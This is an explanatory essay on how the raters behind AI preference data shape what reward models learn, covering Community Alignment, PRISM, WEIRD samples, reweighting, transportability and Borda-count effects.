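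The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each participant saw 20 of them and chose the best of four replies. One was the default reply of Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta language model. The team asked the same model for replies that took different positions on a pair of opposed values, then hand-picked the other three, one for each side and one that balanced them. Professionals translated the prompts and replies into the other languages.

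For 70% of the prompts, the opposed values came from two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance. In a preliminary study with about 200 people per country, preferences varied more on these dimensions than on gender roles or individualism.

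Participants received a score on each dimension. The score on the first was the average of their choices, with a secular-rational choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. In every country, scores clustered around 0.5 on both dimensions, but many people were clearly on one side or the other. The distributions looked much alike across the five countries. Zhang and colleagues judge this from plots of the scores instead of the share of variation that lies between countries, and they conclude that the two dimensions do not explain differences between countries on these prompts.

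This is surprising, because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain a good deal of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the everyday, non-political prompts explain the result. The survey questions covered matters on which countries differ sharply, such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, but religion may not affect how people want to organise their week. Averaging over topics could also hide differences, for example if Indians preferred traditional replies more than Italians did on family matters but less on travel. The result is good evidence that raters in these five countries have similar overall preferences on ordinary requests, but it doesn't show that they would agree about the grief replies.

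The spread within each country is probably smaller than it looks. Participants saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the team divided them equally. The main analysis excluded every choice of the default reply, which Americans chose 61% of the time, so an average American's score on each dimension would depend on about three choices. Someone with no leaning who made three random choices among the three remaining replies would score exactly 0.5 only 26% of the time, and would otherwise appear to lean one way. Many of the people who seem to hold distinct values may have been guessing or reacting to the wording.

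Countries also differed in how often raters chose the default reply, which the scores do not show. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. These figures imply that differences between countries account for only about 3% of the variation in single choices, even though most American choices were for the default and most Indian choices were not. Careless clicking cannot easily explain the gap. Random clicking would select the default 25% of the time, so if Indians otherwise chose as Americans did, about 72% of their choices would have to be random to produce the 35% figure. Indians may have preferred the replies with more distinct values, or the default may have matched American expectations of how a helpful reply sounds. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

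### What the 41% figure means

Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models from several companies and let them answer freely. They had another model, GPT-4o, judge which side of the balanced reply each answer fell on, then averaged the results to score each model on the same two dimensions. They repeated this 20 times per model. In English, nearly all the scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. They call this an "algorithmic monoculture" and report that the models' English replies match only 41% of human preference scores.

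The team calculated the 41% by finding the lowest score any model received on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. Suppose the lowest scores were 0.55 for secular-rational values and 0.60 for self-expression. Someone who scored 0.7 and 0.8 would count as matched, but someone who scored 0.9 and 0.4 would not.

The figure therefore does not mean that 59% of people dislike what the models write. Llama's default reply usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, yet Americans chose it more often than the other three replies combined. People may care more about whether a reply is useful than about the values it expresses.

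Leaving out the default choices probably also made people look more traditional and more concerned with security than they are. Participants who wanted a secular-rational reply often had two to choose from, and the analysis dropped their choice whenever they picked the default. When Zhang and colleagues included those choices, scores shifted towards self-expression in all five countries, although many people remained on the survival side. Scores were still balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

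It also isn't fair to compare how widely people and models vary. A model's score averages its replies to all the prompts on a dimension, so chance affects it far less than a person's score, which may depend on only three prompts. But chance doesn't explain why nearly all the models fall on the same side when people's scores centre on the middle, so that finding is more secure than the exact percentage.

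The models' responses also varied with the language of the prompt. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but in Hindi it wrote that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

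### How similar replies hide preferences

These shared leanings matter when developers put the models' replies in candidate sets. Developers generally draw the replies in a set independently, by asking a model the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of words. If a model writes a spiritual reply to the grief message 4% of the time, a set of four independent replies will include at least one spiritual reply about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴).

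In the other 85%, devout raters have to choose among four secular replies. Like the atheists, they may pick the shortest or the warmest, so the two groups produce the same kind of record. Suppose the developer counts how often raters chose a spiritual reply in the two populations from the earlier example, where 80% and 30% would choose one if they could. Spiritual replies will make up about 12% and 4.5% of all choices, so both populations will appear to want secular comfort.

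A more careful developer could look only at the sets that contain a spiritual reply and recover the 80 and 30. In principle a reward model can do this too, since it learns from the particular replies that raters compared. But comparisons that include a spiritual reply are a small part of the data, and the model may instead learn other differences between the replies, such as length.

Zhang and colleagues found that making a model's choice of words more random did not reliably make the values in its replies more varied. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o produced four replies that all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off.

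Their remedy, as in Community Alignment, is to have one model write the replies together. Here the instruction was "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Each reply then depends on the ones before it, so a secular first reply makes another secular reply less likely. The paper calls this negatively correlated sampling. For the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's replies now proposed talking through the unfinished task, another suggested working on it for just five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. Although the instruction mentioned neither traditional nor survival values, the share of candidate sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, averaged across models, and the share with at least one survival reply rose from 30% to 53%.

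### What models learned from each kind of candidate set

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether more varied candidate sets help a model learn a preference. They built three datasets from PRISM's opening messages. One had replies that Llama wrote independently, one had PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and one had replies that Llama wrote together as a set. GPT-4o replaced the raters and, for each target value, such as traditional values, picked the reply in each set that best expressed it. The team trained models on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare their replies with those of the original models on 608 new messages. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's reply to express the target value more strongly. A rate of 50% means that training had changed nothing.

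The table shows win rates for the larger of two Llama models after it was trained directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, a common method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

| Target value | Independent replies, one model | PRISM replies, 21 models | Replies written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
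| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference because the models had the same leanings. When all the replies in a set were equally traditional, the judge's choice among them was arbitrary, so the model could learn little from it.

The paper summarises the results as an improvement from near chance to around 70–90% for methods that retrain the model. This overstates the gain for secular-rational values, where those methods reached only 55–70%, probably because the original models already leaned that way and had less room to change. Simply showing a model ten examples of preferred replies worked less well. When the target was survival values, the smaller model scored 43% even with the varied replies, which is worse than no change.

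In some experiments, part of the gap may come from a stronger penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, which limits what a model can learn. The team often had to set this stronger penalty in the reinforcement learning runs when the replies were independent, because the models otherwise collapsed into refusing or answering "no". But for the smaller model and traditional values, the penalty was the same with independent replies as with replies written together, and the win rate still rose from 51% to 83%.

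GPT-4o was an imperfect judge, agreeing with the team's own labels on about 80% to 91% of the survey replies, depending on the language and dimension. On 120 comparisons of replies to PRISM messages, it scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one. Zhang and colleagues answer that these errors do not undermine their main finding, because the models were learning the judge's own preferences and failed to learn even those from independent replies. This is a good answer, but it does less to support the claim that varied replies help a model learn what people want, since no human rater took part. The judge's instructions also associated survival values with low trust and low tolerance, which a person who wants practical advice about money need not share, so a model trained this way may have learned a caricature of those values.

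The choice of dimensions matters less for the negative result than for the positive one. If a model cannot learn two of the broadest differences in human values from standard data, it is unlikely to learn subtler ones. But varied replies might help with these two dimensions and not with others, such as humour or politeness, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that varied replies help is weaker.

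### The raters behind Community Alignment

The resulting dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters, who are different people from the 15,000 in the survey. The raters lived in the same five countries, with the most in India (1,192). In the first round of each conversation, they saw three replies that Llama had written together and one default reply. In later rounds, Llama wrote all four together. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

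Unlike the survey participants, the raters were not representative of their countries. A data-labelling company recruited them, at rates from $28 to $90 an hour, and the team had trouble finding older people and people with less schooling. In India, 69% of raters were men, 74% were under 35 and 82% had completed a degree or other post-secondary education. The team selected 2,215 raters who match their countries reasonably well by age, gender and ethnicity, but this did not correct for education. Comparing Indian with American raters in these data therefore largely means comparing educated people.

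The survey is also better suited to comparing countries because its participants judged translations of the same replies. In the dataset, translators worked on the prepared prompts, but if Llama wrote the Hindi replies itself, they may lean towards different values from the English ones, as some models' replies did in the survey. The prepared prompts also avoided politics, physical health and human rights, where countries might differ most, although raters wrote some prompts of their own on whatever mattered to them. *PLURAL* used only the comparisons based on those prompts and still had 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, far more than PRISM could supply.

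A dataset with varied values can still lack variety in other respects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined whether Community Alignment's raters reward replies that agree with the user. In English conversations where the user had made a claim, the chosen reply was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. This suggests that the raters had little preference for agreement. But in the remaining 68% of pairs the two replies were equally agreeable, so the raters could not have shown such a preference in most of the data.

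### Common, national and individual preferences

The best evidence for a common core in these datasets is that people agree on very general wishes. PRISM's participants rated how important it was for an AI system to be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average ratings were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. The average was only 54 for whether it should reflect their own values, and ratings varied widely. What participants called important also correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring one reply to another, so even the general agreement is a weak guide to their choices. The participants were all English-speaking internet workers, who may share expectations from using the same software.

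Evidence of national differences is weaker. In PRISM's open answers, Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and people from German-speaking Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for caution. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present these results as exploratory. They chose which characteristics to analyse using the same answers they then tested, which makes chance patterns look more significant than they are. Having a graduate degree made almost as much difference to how often people asked for truthfulness (11 points) as coming from Latin America. The survey's figures for the default reply are more reliable because they come from 3,000 people per country, but they concern one model's style more than any particular value.

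Most of the variation is therefore within countries. Some of it reflects lasting differences between people, and some reflects carelessness, mood or the wording of a reply. Researchers can separate these by checking whether each person's choices are consistent. If raters who choose the spiritual reply to the grief message also choose traditional replies about weddings and raising children, they probably hold a stable value. If their choices on one prompt do not help predict their choices on the next, much of the apparent variety of values is noise. PRISM's median of six conversations per person is too few for this test. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so researchers could randomly split each rater's choices in half and see how closely the halves match.

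## When preferences learned from one population apply to another

A rater who chooses consistently has a stable preference, but people elsewhere may not share it. Developers can't ask everyone who will use a system, so they ask people they can easily reach and apply the answers more widely. The simplest argument for doing this has two premises:

1. Raters share a common human nature with everyone else.
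2. The preference that the developer is measuring depends only on human nature.

If both are true, the raters' choices hold for everyone, and any convenient sample will do.

Behavioural scientists often assume, without saying so, that populations vary little or that their usual participants represent the species as well as anyone else, according to *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010). A more careful version of this assumption appears in a reply to *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. The reply suggests that designers start from their own idea of human values, helped by a random sample of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and that the AI system then revise that idea by observing people. Its example of a shared value, which almost any sample would hold, is that someone dying of cancer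 should be saved. The post's author answers that agreement is much harder to find once an issue becomes political, but accepts that most people in most cultures think murder is worse than assault and assault is worse than theft.

The first premise is plausible, at least if human nature means the mechanisms that Tooby and Cosmides describe. The second is false for many preferences. Wanting the spiritual reply to the grief message usually depends on having a faith, such as Catholicism or Hinduism, and people aren't born with one.

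A preference learned from one population can apply to another even if it isn't innate, as long as the circumstances it depends on are the same in both. For example, readers in Ohio and Uttar Pradesh probably both dislike a reply that stops in the middle of a sentence, even though reading is a learned skill. A convenient sample can therefore be good enough for some preferences and useless for others, so the developer has to know what each preference depends on.

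### Who the raters were

The early datasets came from small groups. In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained on the judgments of about 40 contractors. It found them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The research team described them as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

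OpenAI selected these contractors partly because their judgments agreed with those of its own researchers. It also tested whether their preferences carried over to other raters. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of raters left out of the training 69.6% of the time. The small drop shows that preferences carried over between contractors. But all the raters had come through the same two companies, passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so the test doesn't show whether their preferences would carry over to the public.

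Anthropic published its helpful-and-harmless data in the same year. It recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk and hired others through Upwork. It let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, without detailed rules. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, so the researchers' judgments would have been a poor substitute even for those of the company's own contractors.

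Large developers have since tended to disclose less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of how the company built its datasets, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) said that workers on data platforms selected preferred replies and tested the models, and that Anthropic used only platforms committed to fair pay. The card did not give the number of workers or where they lived. Research datasets have become more open over the same period, and PRISM and Community Alignment publish information about each rater.

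A model's answers are a poor guide to who its raters were. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports on a study that put World Values Survey questions to ChatGPT and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. ChatGPT's answers most resembled those from Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Yet in a demographic survey of InstructGPT's raters, more respondents were Filipino or Bangladeshi than Western. ChatGPT's raters may have been different people, but the Western answers could also come from the text the model learned from, or from instructions that American researchers wrote for raters in Manila.

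### The case against Western samples

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan made the best-known objection to convenience samples in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010). They called the usual participants in psychology experiments WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who found that 96% of samples in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Many of the participants were American undergraduates.

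Henrich and colleagues argued that WEIRD participants are a narrow sample and, more controversially, an atypical one. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) summarises their argument: where good cross-cultural research exists, WEIRD participants tend to be outliers on the traits that vary, including visual perception, fairness and cooperation.

Preferences learned from an outlier population predict those of other populations less accurately. Suppose that countries' averages on some preference have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer picks one country at random and uses its average to predict another's, the prediction will typically be wrong by about 14 points (√(10² + 10²)). If the chosen country is 20 points from the worldwide average, the typical error rises to about 22 points (√(10² + 20²)). Adding more raters from the same country would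 not reduce either error.

However, the review does not show how often WEIRD participants are outliers on human preferences in general. Henrich and colleagues could review only existing comparisons, and researchers are more likely to take an experiment to a distant society if they expect an interesting difference. The comparisons are enough to refute a general presumption that students can represent everyone, but they don't cover a random sample of preferences.

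Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accept that psychologists recruit too narrowly but question some of the reported differences between populations. They suggest that results in economic games may vary because people interpret the situation differently, not because their psychology is deeply different. The Au and Gnau players who refused large offers, for example, may care about fairness as much as anyone else. This is a good defence of a shared human nature, but it doesn't justify using a convenience sample, since raters in Ohio cannot show how people in Papua New Guinea would understand an offer.

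### The Müller-Lyer illusion

One of the most famous examples in the debate is a visual illusion in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures. American students saw a strong illusion, while the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, hardly seemed to see it. The researchers proposed that people who grow up around rooms with square corners learn to read the fins as signs of depth.

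Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. Some other animals also see the illusion. Blindfolded people feel it when they trace raised lines with a finger, and in one experiment it was about as strong by touch as by sight. In north India, surgeons removed cataracts from nine children who had been blind since birth or soon after. When researchers tested the children shortly after their eyepatches came off, all nine judged the line with outward-opening fins to be longer in every version of the figure. Henrich and his co-authors object that nine is a tiny sample. But if each child had been guessing, the chance that all nine would pick that line on any given version is 1 in 512.

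Amir and Firestone also re-examined the older cross-cultural results. Around 1900, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the forests of India, saw a stronger illusion than English participants did. The carpentry theory predicts the opposite. But the Urali and Sholaga also saw a significantly stronger illusion than the Toda, another Indian people. The evidence therefore counts more against the claim that Western surroundings create the illusion than against the claim that its strength varies between populations.

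If Amir and Firestone are right, people almost everywhere share the features of perception that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion, so a convenient sample is nearly good enough for studying it. They don't extend this claim to preferences. They call it indisputable that the societies people grow up in shape their political views, taste in art, choice of food and religious commitments. Developers ask raters about these matters far more often than they ask them to compare the lengths of lines.

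### Many Labs 2

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) provides broader evidence that samples may matter less than Henrich and colleagues feared. The project tried to replicate 28 published psychological findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the findings reappeared in the original direction at the usual significance level. The size of an effect depended more on which finding was tested than on who took part. Eleven of the 28 effects varied across samples by more than chance would explain, but most of this variation was slight. In an exploratory comparison, WEIRD and less WEIRD countries differed little.

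Some of this uniformity arises because 13 of the findings failed to replicate, and an effect that doesn't exist will be close to zero everywhere. Most of the variation was in the largest effects.

A uniform effect also doesn't imply uniform preferences. Suppose that adding a kind opening sentence to the spiritual reply raises the share of raters who choose it from 70% to 80% in one population and from 20% to 30% in another. The effect is 10 points in both, so a project like Many Labs 2 would report no variation in the effect, even though most raters in one population prefer a different reply from most raters in the other.

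*Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the project could hardly have detected cultural differences. Americans made up 39% of the participants, and most of the others were also from Western countries. The project's researchers recruited through universities and Mechanical Turk, which in poor countries reach mainly educated people with internet access. On Muthukrishna and colleagues' scale of cultural distance, the average participant was 0.062 from the United States, closer than Germany is (0.069). This comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because the Americans count as zero. Without them the average is about 0.10, which is still well below the most distant countries, at about 0.3.

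The division into two groups of countries was also crude. It put Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay. It also classified people by the country where they took part, although in the United Arab Emirates up to 61% of the participants at a site were migrants.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then simulated studies with the same mix of countries. They gave each simulated study an effect of typical size in the United States and made it shrink with cultural distance until it disappeared in the most distant countries. Comparing WEIRD with less WEIRD countries detected this pattern only 28% of the time, and only 4% of the time when the effect fell by half instead of disappearing. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan are among the co-authors, so they were defending their own thesis. The paper's reanalysis of the real data with a finer measure of culture also did not substantially change the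 original conclusions. But the simulation is a good reason not to treat the small difference in Many Labs 2 as evidence that culture has little influence.

The reanalysis also bears on Mill's prediction about people who move. In 12 of the 23 studies the team could compare, migrants to the United States responded differently from participants born there. The team treats this result as exploratory. They did not account for how long migrants had lived in the country or how old they were when they arrived, so the analysis cannot show whether the differences fade as circumstances change.

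### Reweighting a sample

A developer who has an unrepresentative sample can try to correct it by counting some raters' choices more than others. This is called reweighting. Suppose that 80% of religious raters and 20% of non-religious raters choose the spiritual reply. In a population that is 30% religious, the expected share is

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 20% = 38%

and in one that is 80% religious it is

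0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 20% = 68%.

The developer only needs a census or survey showing how many people in the second population are religious, and doesn't have to collect new choices from that population. If the calculation is right, most people in the first population want the secular reply and most in the second want the spiritual one, even though religious people have the same preferences in both places, as do non-religious people.

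The calculation fails if the rates within the groups also differ. Non-religious people in the second population may have grown up among neighbours who prayed at every funeral, and half of them may find the spiritual reply consoling. The true figure is then

0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 50% = 74%.

An error of 6 points does little harm here because few people in the second population are non-religious. In a third population that is only 30% religious, the same change would raise the share from 38% to 59% and reverse the majority.

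Reweighting also needs enough raters from each group. If only 3 of a developer's 100 raters are religious and the target population is 80% religious, those 3 people determine most of the result. By a standard formula, the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 5 raters in a sample that matches the target population. If none of the raters are religious, reweighting can't produce an estimate.

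Dividing people more finely makes it more likely that the rates within each group are the same everywhere, but it leaves fewer raters per group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups. Community Alignment's 3,603 raters would average between three and four per group, and many groups would be empty. Statisticians can use a model to estimate the rates in small or empty groups from those in similar groups, but this requires further assumptions.

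Developers often balance their samples by age and gender because those figures are easy to get. Balancing corrects little if age and gender hardly affect the preference, as Falk and colleagues found for patience. An American sample balanced by age and gender would still reflect Americans' willingness to wait for money.

### What has to stay the same

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result from one population can be carried to another in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014). They were concerned with the effects of actions, such as giving patients a drug. Showing raters a particular candidate set is also an action, and the effect is the choice that follows. If x is the candidate set, y the choice and z a characteristic such as religion, their simplest formula is

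P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

where the sum runs over the values of z, P refers to the population the developer studied and P* to the new one. In words, the developer takes the rate of each choice within each group from the old population and the size of each group from the new one. This is the reweighting calculation.

To find out whether the formula applies, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and mark every variable that may work differently in the two populations. The formula is valid if, among people with the same value of z, none of the marked differences affects the choice. In the grief example, religious people must respond to the replies in the same way in both populations, and so must non-religious people. The condition fails if non-religious people have different upbringings in the two places and upbringing affects their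 choices.

Adjusting a figure from one population to fit another can make it wrong if the adjustment is for something that differs between the populations but doesn't cause the preference. Suppose half the people in each of two countries are believers, and in both countries 80% of believers and 20% of non-believers choose the spiritual reply. The true figure is then 50% in both. But the developer records churchgoing instead of belief. In the first country 80% of believers go to church, and in the second only 20% do, because there are few churches. No non-believers go in either country. In the first country, 80% of churchgoers and 30% of non-churchgoers choose the spiritual reply. Only 10% of people in the second country are churchgoers, so reweighting the first country's results predicts 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 30% = 35% for the second, whereas the unadjusted 50% was correct.

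Mill demanded much the same when he warned against applying English maxims to the French without knowing what made them true in England. Pearl and Bareinboim add an exact procedure for deciding, once the causes are known, which figures can be carried over and which must be collected again. But someone still has to supply the causal diagram, and choices from the first population, however many, cannot show that upbringing works the same way in the second. That knowledge has to come from other research or from asking some people in the second population.

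### Agents that learned from two groups

Another approach is to let an AI system learn from the behaviour of the community it will serve. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an online game in which two cooks make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. The cook on the left has onions close by, while the one on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook can pass an onion across a small bridge, but this leaves less time to make soup in each 60-second round.

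The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 110 identified as Latino and 190 as White. They thought another person controlled the second cook, but a computer program did. In the first round, Latino participants passed 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but the reported test result implies that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation between individuals. Gender may also have contributed to the difference, because Oliveira and colleagues report that it was related to sharing, and about 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants.

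The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring what someone values from what they do. The program estimates how rewarding each feature of the game is, trains an agent to maximize that reward, and compares the agent's movements with those of the human players. It then adjusts the estimate to reduce the mismatch and repeats. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the model trained on Latino participants and 0.08 in the model trained on White participants.

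The difference carried over to six new kitchens in which the researchers had moved the onions, counters or players. The agent trained on Latino data always put a higher relative value on sharing. It also donated more often in a different task, where an agent with a regular income could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent at each step.

For this second transfer, the researchers decided by hand that "other agent has onion" in the kitchen corresponded to "other agent has the resource" in the donation task, and carried the values across. An agent that receives 0.27 when another agent has money will naturally tend to give more than one that receives 0.08. The result shows that the method can apply a learned value to a new task once someone has specified what the tasks have in common. No people played the donation game, so we don't know whether Latino and White people would differ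 in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this with people. They also cite research in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If the description of a game can change how people play it, a value learned in the kitchen task may not apply to donating money.

The later rounds of the soup game also cast doubt on what the agents learned. In the second round, every participant took the harder side of the kitchen and was randomly paired with a program that either passed them onions or never helped. Back on the easy side for the third round, people who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. Because the help was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a minute of help made people more generous. The difference between Latino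 and White participants was no longer statistically significant. The agents had learned only from the first round, so what they had learned was out of date for many of the same people a few minutes later.

### Choosing raters and reporting who they were

Before recruiting raters, a developer should identify the population that will use the system and list what might cause its preferences to differ from those of the available raters. For the grief message, the list would include religion, upbringing, language and experience with chatbots. The developer can record these characteristics and recruit enough raters from each group. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues similarly recommend choosing populations based on a theory about where differences are likely.

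Part of the budget should go to testing predictions in a population unlike the original one. In the reweighting example, the developer predicted 68% and the actual figure was 74%. With 100 raters drawn at random from the second population, the margin of error would be about 9 points, so the test would often miss the mistake. Detecting it fairly reliably would take about 500 raters. Asking 50 non-religious people would be cheaper and more informative, because the developer expects 20% of them to choose the spiritual reply and about 50% actually would. Such a test is most useful in the group whose behaviour the developer knows least about.

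Other people can judge where a dataset applies only if the developer reports:

- how many raters took part, and what share of the choices came from the most active ones
- where they live and were born, when any migrants arrived, and their languages, age, gender, education and religion
- how the developer recruited, paid and screened them, including whether it selected people who agreed with its own staff
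- what instructions they read and how the developer made the candidate sets
- how often raters agreed, both within and between groups

Ideally the developer would link these characteristics to each choice, since no one can reweight the data using national totals alone. But publishing them for each person can reveal who the raters are, especially when a dataset has only one or two people from a country. In that case the developer can combine small groups in the public version and give the full records to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

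## What a reward model learns when populations disagree

The standard reward model ignores where raters live, even if the developer has recorded it. Suppose that 30% of raters in country A and 80% in country B choose the spiritual reply to the grief message, and that A supplies 75% of the comparisons. The pooled rate is

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 80% = 42.5%.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which converts choice rates into scores, then gives the secular reply a 0.30 lead. The reward model applies the same scores in both countries, so it ranks the secular reply first even in B, where four in five raters chose the spiritual one. If the developer weights the two countries equally, the pooled rate for the spiritual reply is 55%. That reply then leads by 0.20, and most people in A get the reply they would have rejected.

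The ranking switches when A's share of the data passes 60%. That share may depend only on where the labelling company found workers. Even a lead of 0.30 matters, because strong training magnifies it.

### Borda count

With three or more replies, pooling can also rank one reply first even though most raters prefer another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's country or religion. They prove that a model trained in the standard way on such data ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by the average rate at which raters prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each reply any score.

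Training adjusts a reward model's scores until each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. The scores cannot always match the result of every comparison, because each option has only one score.

Suppose raters compare three replies: the spiritual one (x), a warm secular one (y) and a curt secular one (z). Devout raters, 60% of the total, rank them x, y, z. The other 40% rank them y, z, x.

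| Reply | Preferred to x | Preferred to y | Preferred to z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (spiritual) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| y (warm secular) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| z (curt secular) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The warm secular reply gets the highest score, and the fitted scores predict that 58% of raters would choose it over the spiritual reply, when only 40% would. If the developer drops the curt reply, which nobody ranked first, the spiritual reply gets the highest score instead. So the choice of which replies to compare can decide which of two good replies a chatbot learns to write, even when the raters stay the same.

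Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If just over a third of the devout raters pretended to prefer the curt reply to the warm one, y would lose enough comparisons for x to win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to reward such misreporting, though raters would need to know or guess how others were choosing.

The ranking depends on the assumption of equal comparisons. Suppose raters instead see all three replies at once and pick the best, and the developer breaks each pick into pairs. Nobody picks the curt reply, so it loses every recorded comparison, and x beats y because 60% of raters chose x. The same opinions now produce the opposite ranking. Real datasets also have few comparisons per prompt, and the reward model must generalise from other prompts, so Borda count is only a rough guide to what it will learn.

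### How much each choice matters

Comparisons also don't record how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer replies that don't mention the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 50, mentioning it gains users 9.2 units on average, yet replies that mention it lose four out of five comparisons.

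Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A reward model can get this ranking wrong even when the majority prefers the more beneficial reply in every pair. Suppose 60% of raters are devout, and replies x, y and z are worth 10, 5 and 0 to each of them, and 0, 2 and 1 to each of the others. The average benefits are 6, 3.8 and 0.4, and the majority's choice in every pair matches that order, but the reward model ranks y first.

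They also describe a case in which pooling works. If factors missing from the model's input add independent random noise of the same kind to each option, the learned ranking will normally match the ranking by average benefit. Momentary lapses of attention might add noise of this kind, but religious differences don't, because they push many raters in the same direction on the same reply.

One remedy is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which some raters had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When they trained one version of the model on each part separately, the replies explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they combined the parts without labeling which judgments came from which part, the figure fell to 53%.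 A developer could use such a drop as a warning that raters disagree systematically, though it would not identify which raters hold which preferences.

### One model per country

A developer who knows the raters' countries can train a separate model for each. In the grief example, 70% of people in A and 80% in B would then get the reply they prefer, an average of 75%, compared with 55% if everyone got the spiritual reply and 45% if everyone got the secular one. But each model needs enough data from its own country, and few datasets have it.

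*PLURAL* tries to fill the gap with survey answers. The researchers started with the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, and kept the questions about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing. For the first release, they selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by sex, age and education. They gave a language model each person's demographic details and answers, and it wrote requests for advice, each with a reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably reject. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply says no. The process produced about 500,000 comparisons, all in English.

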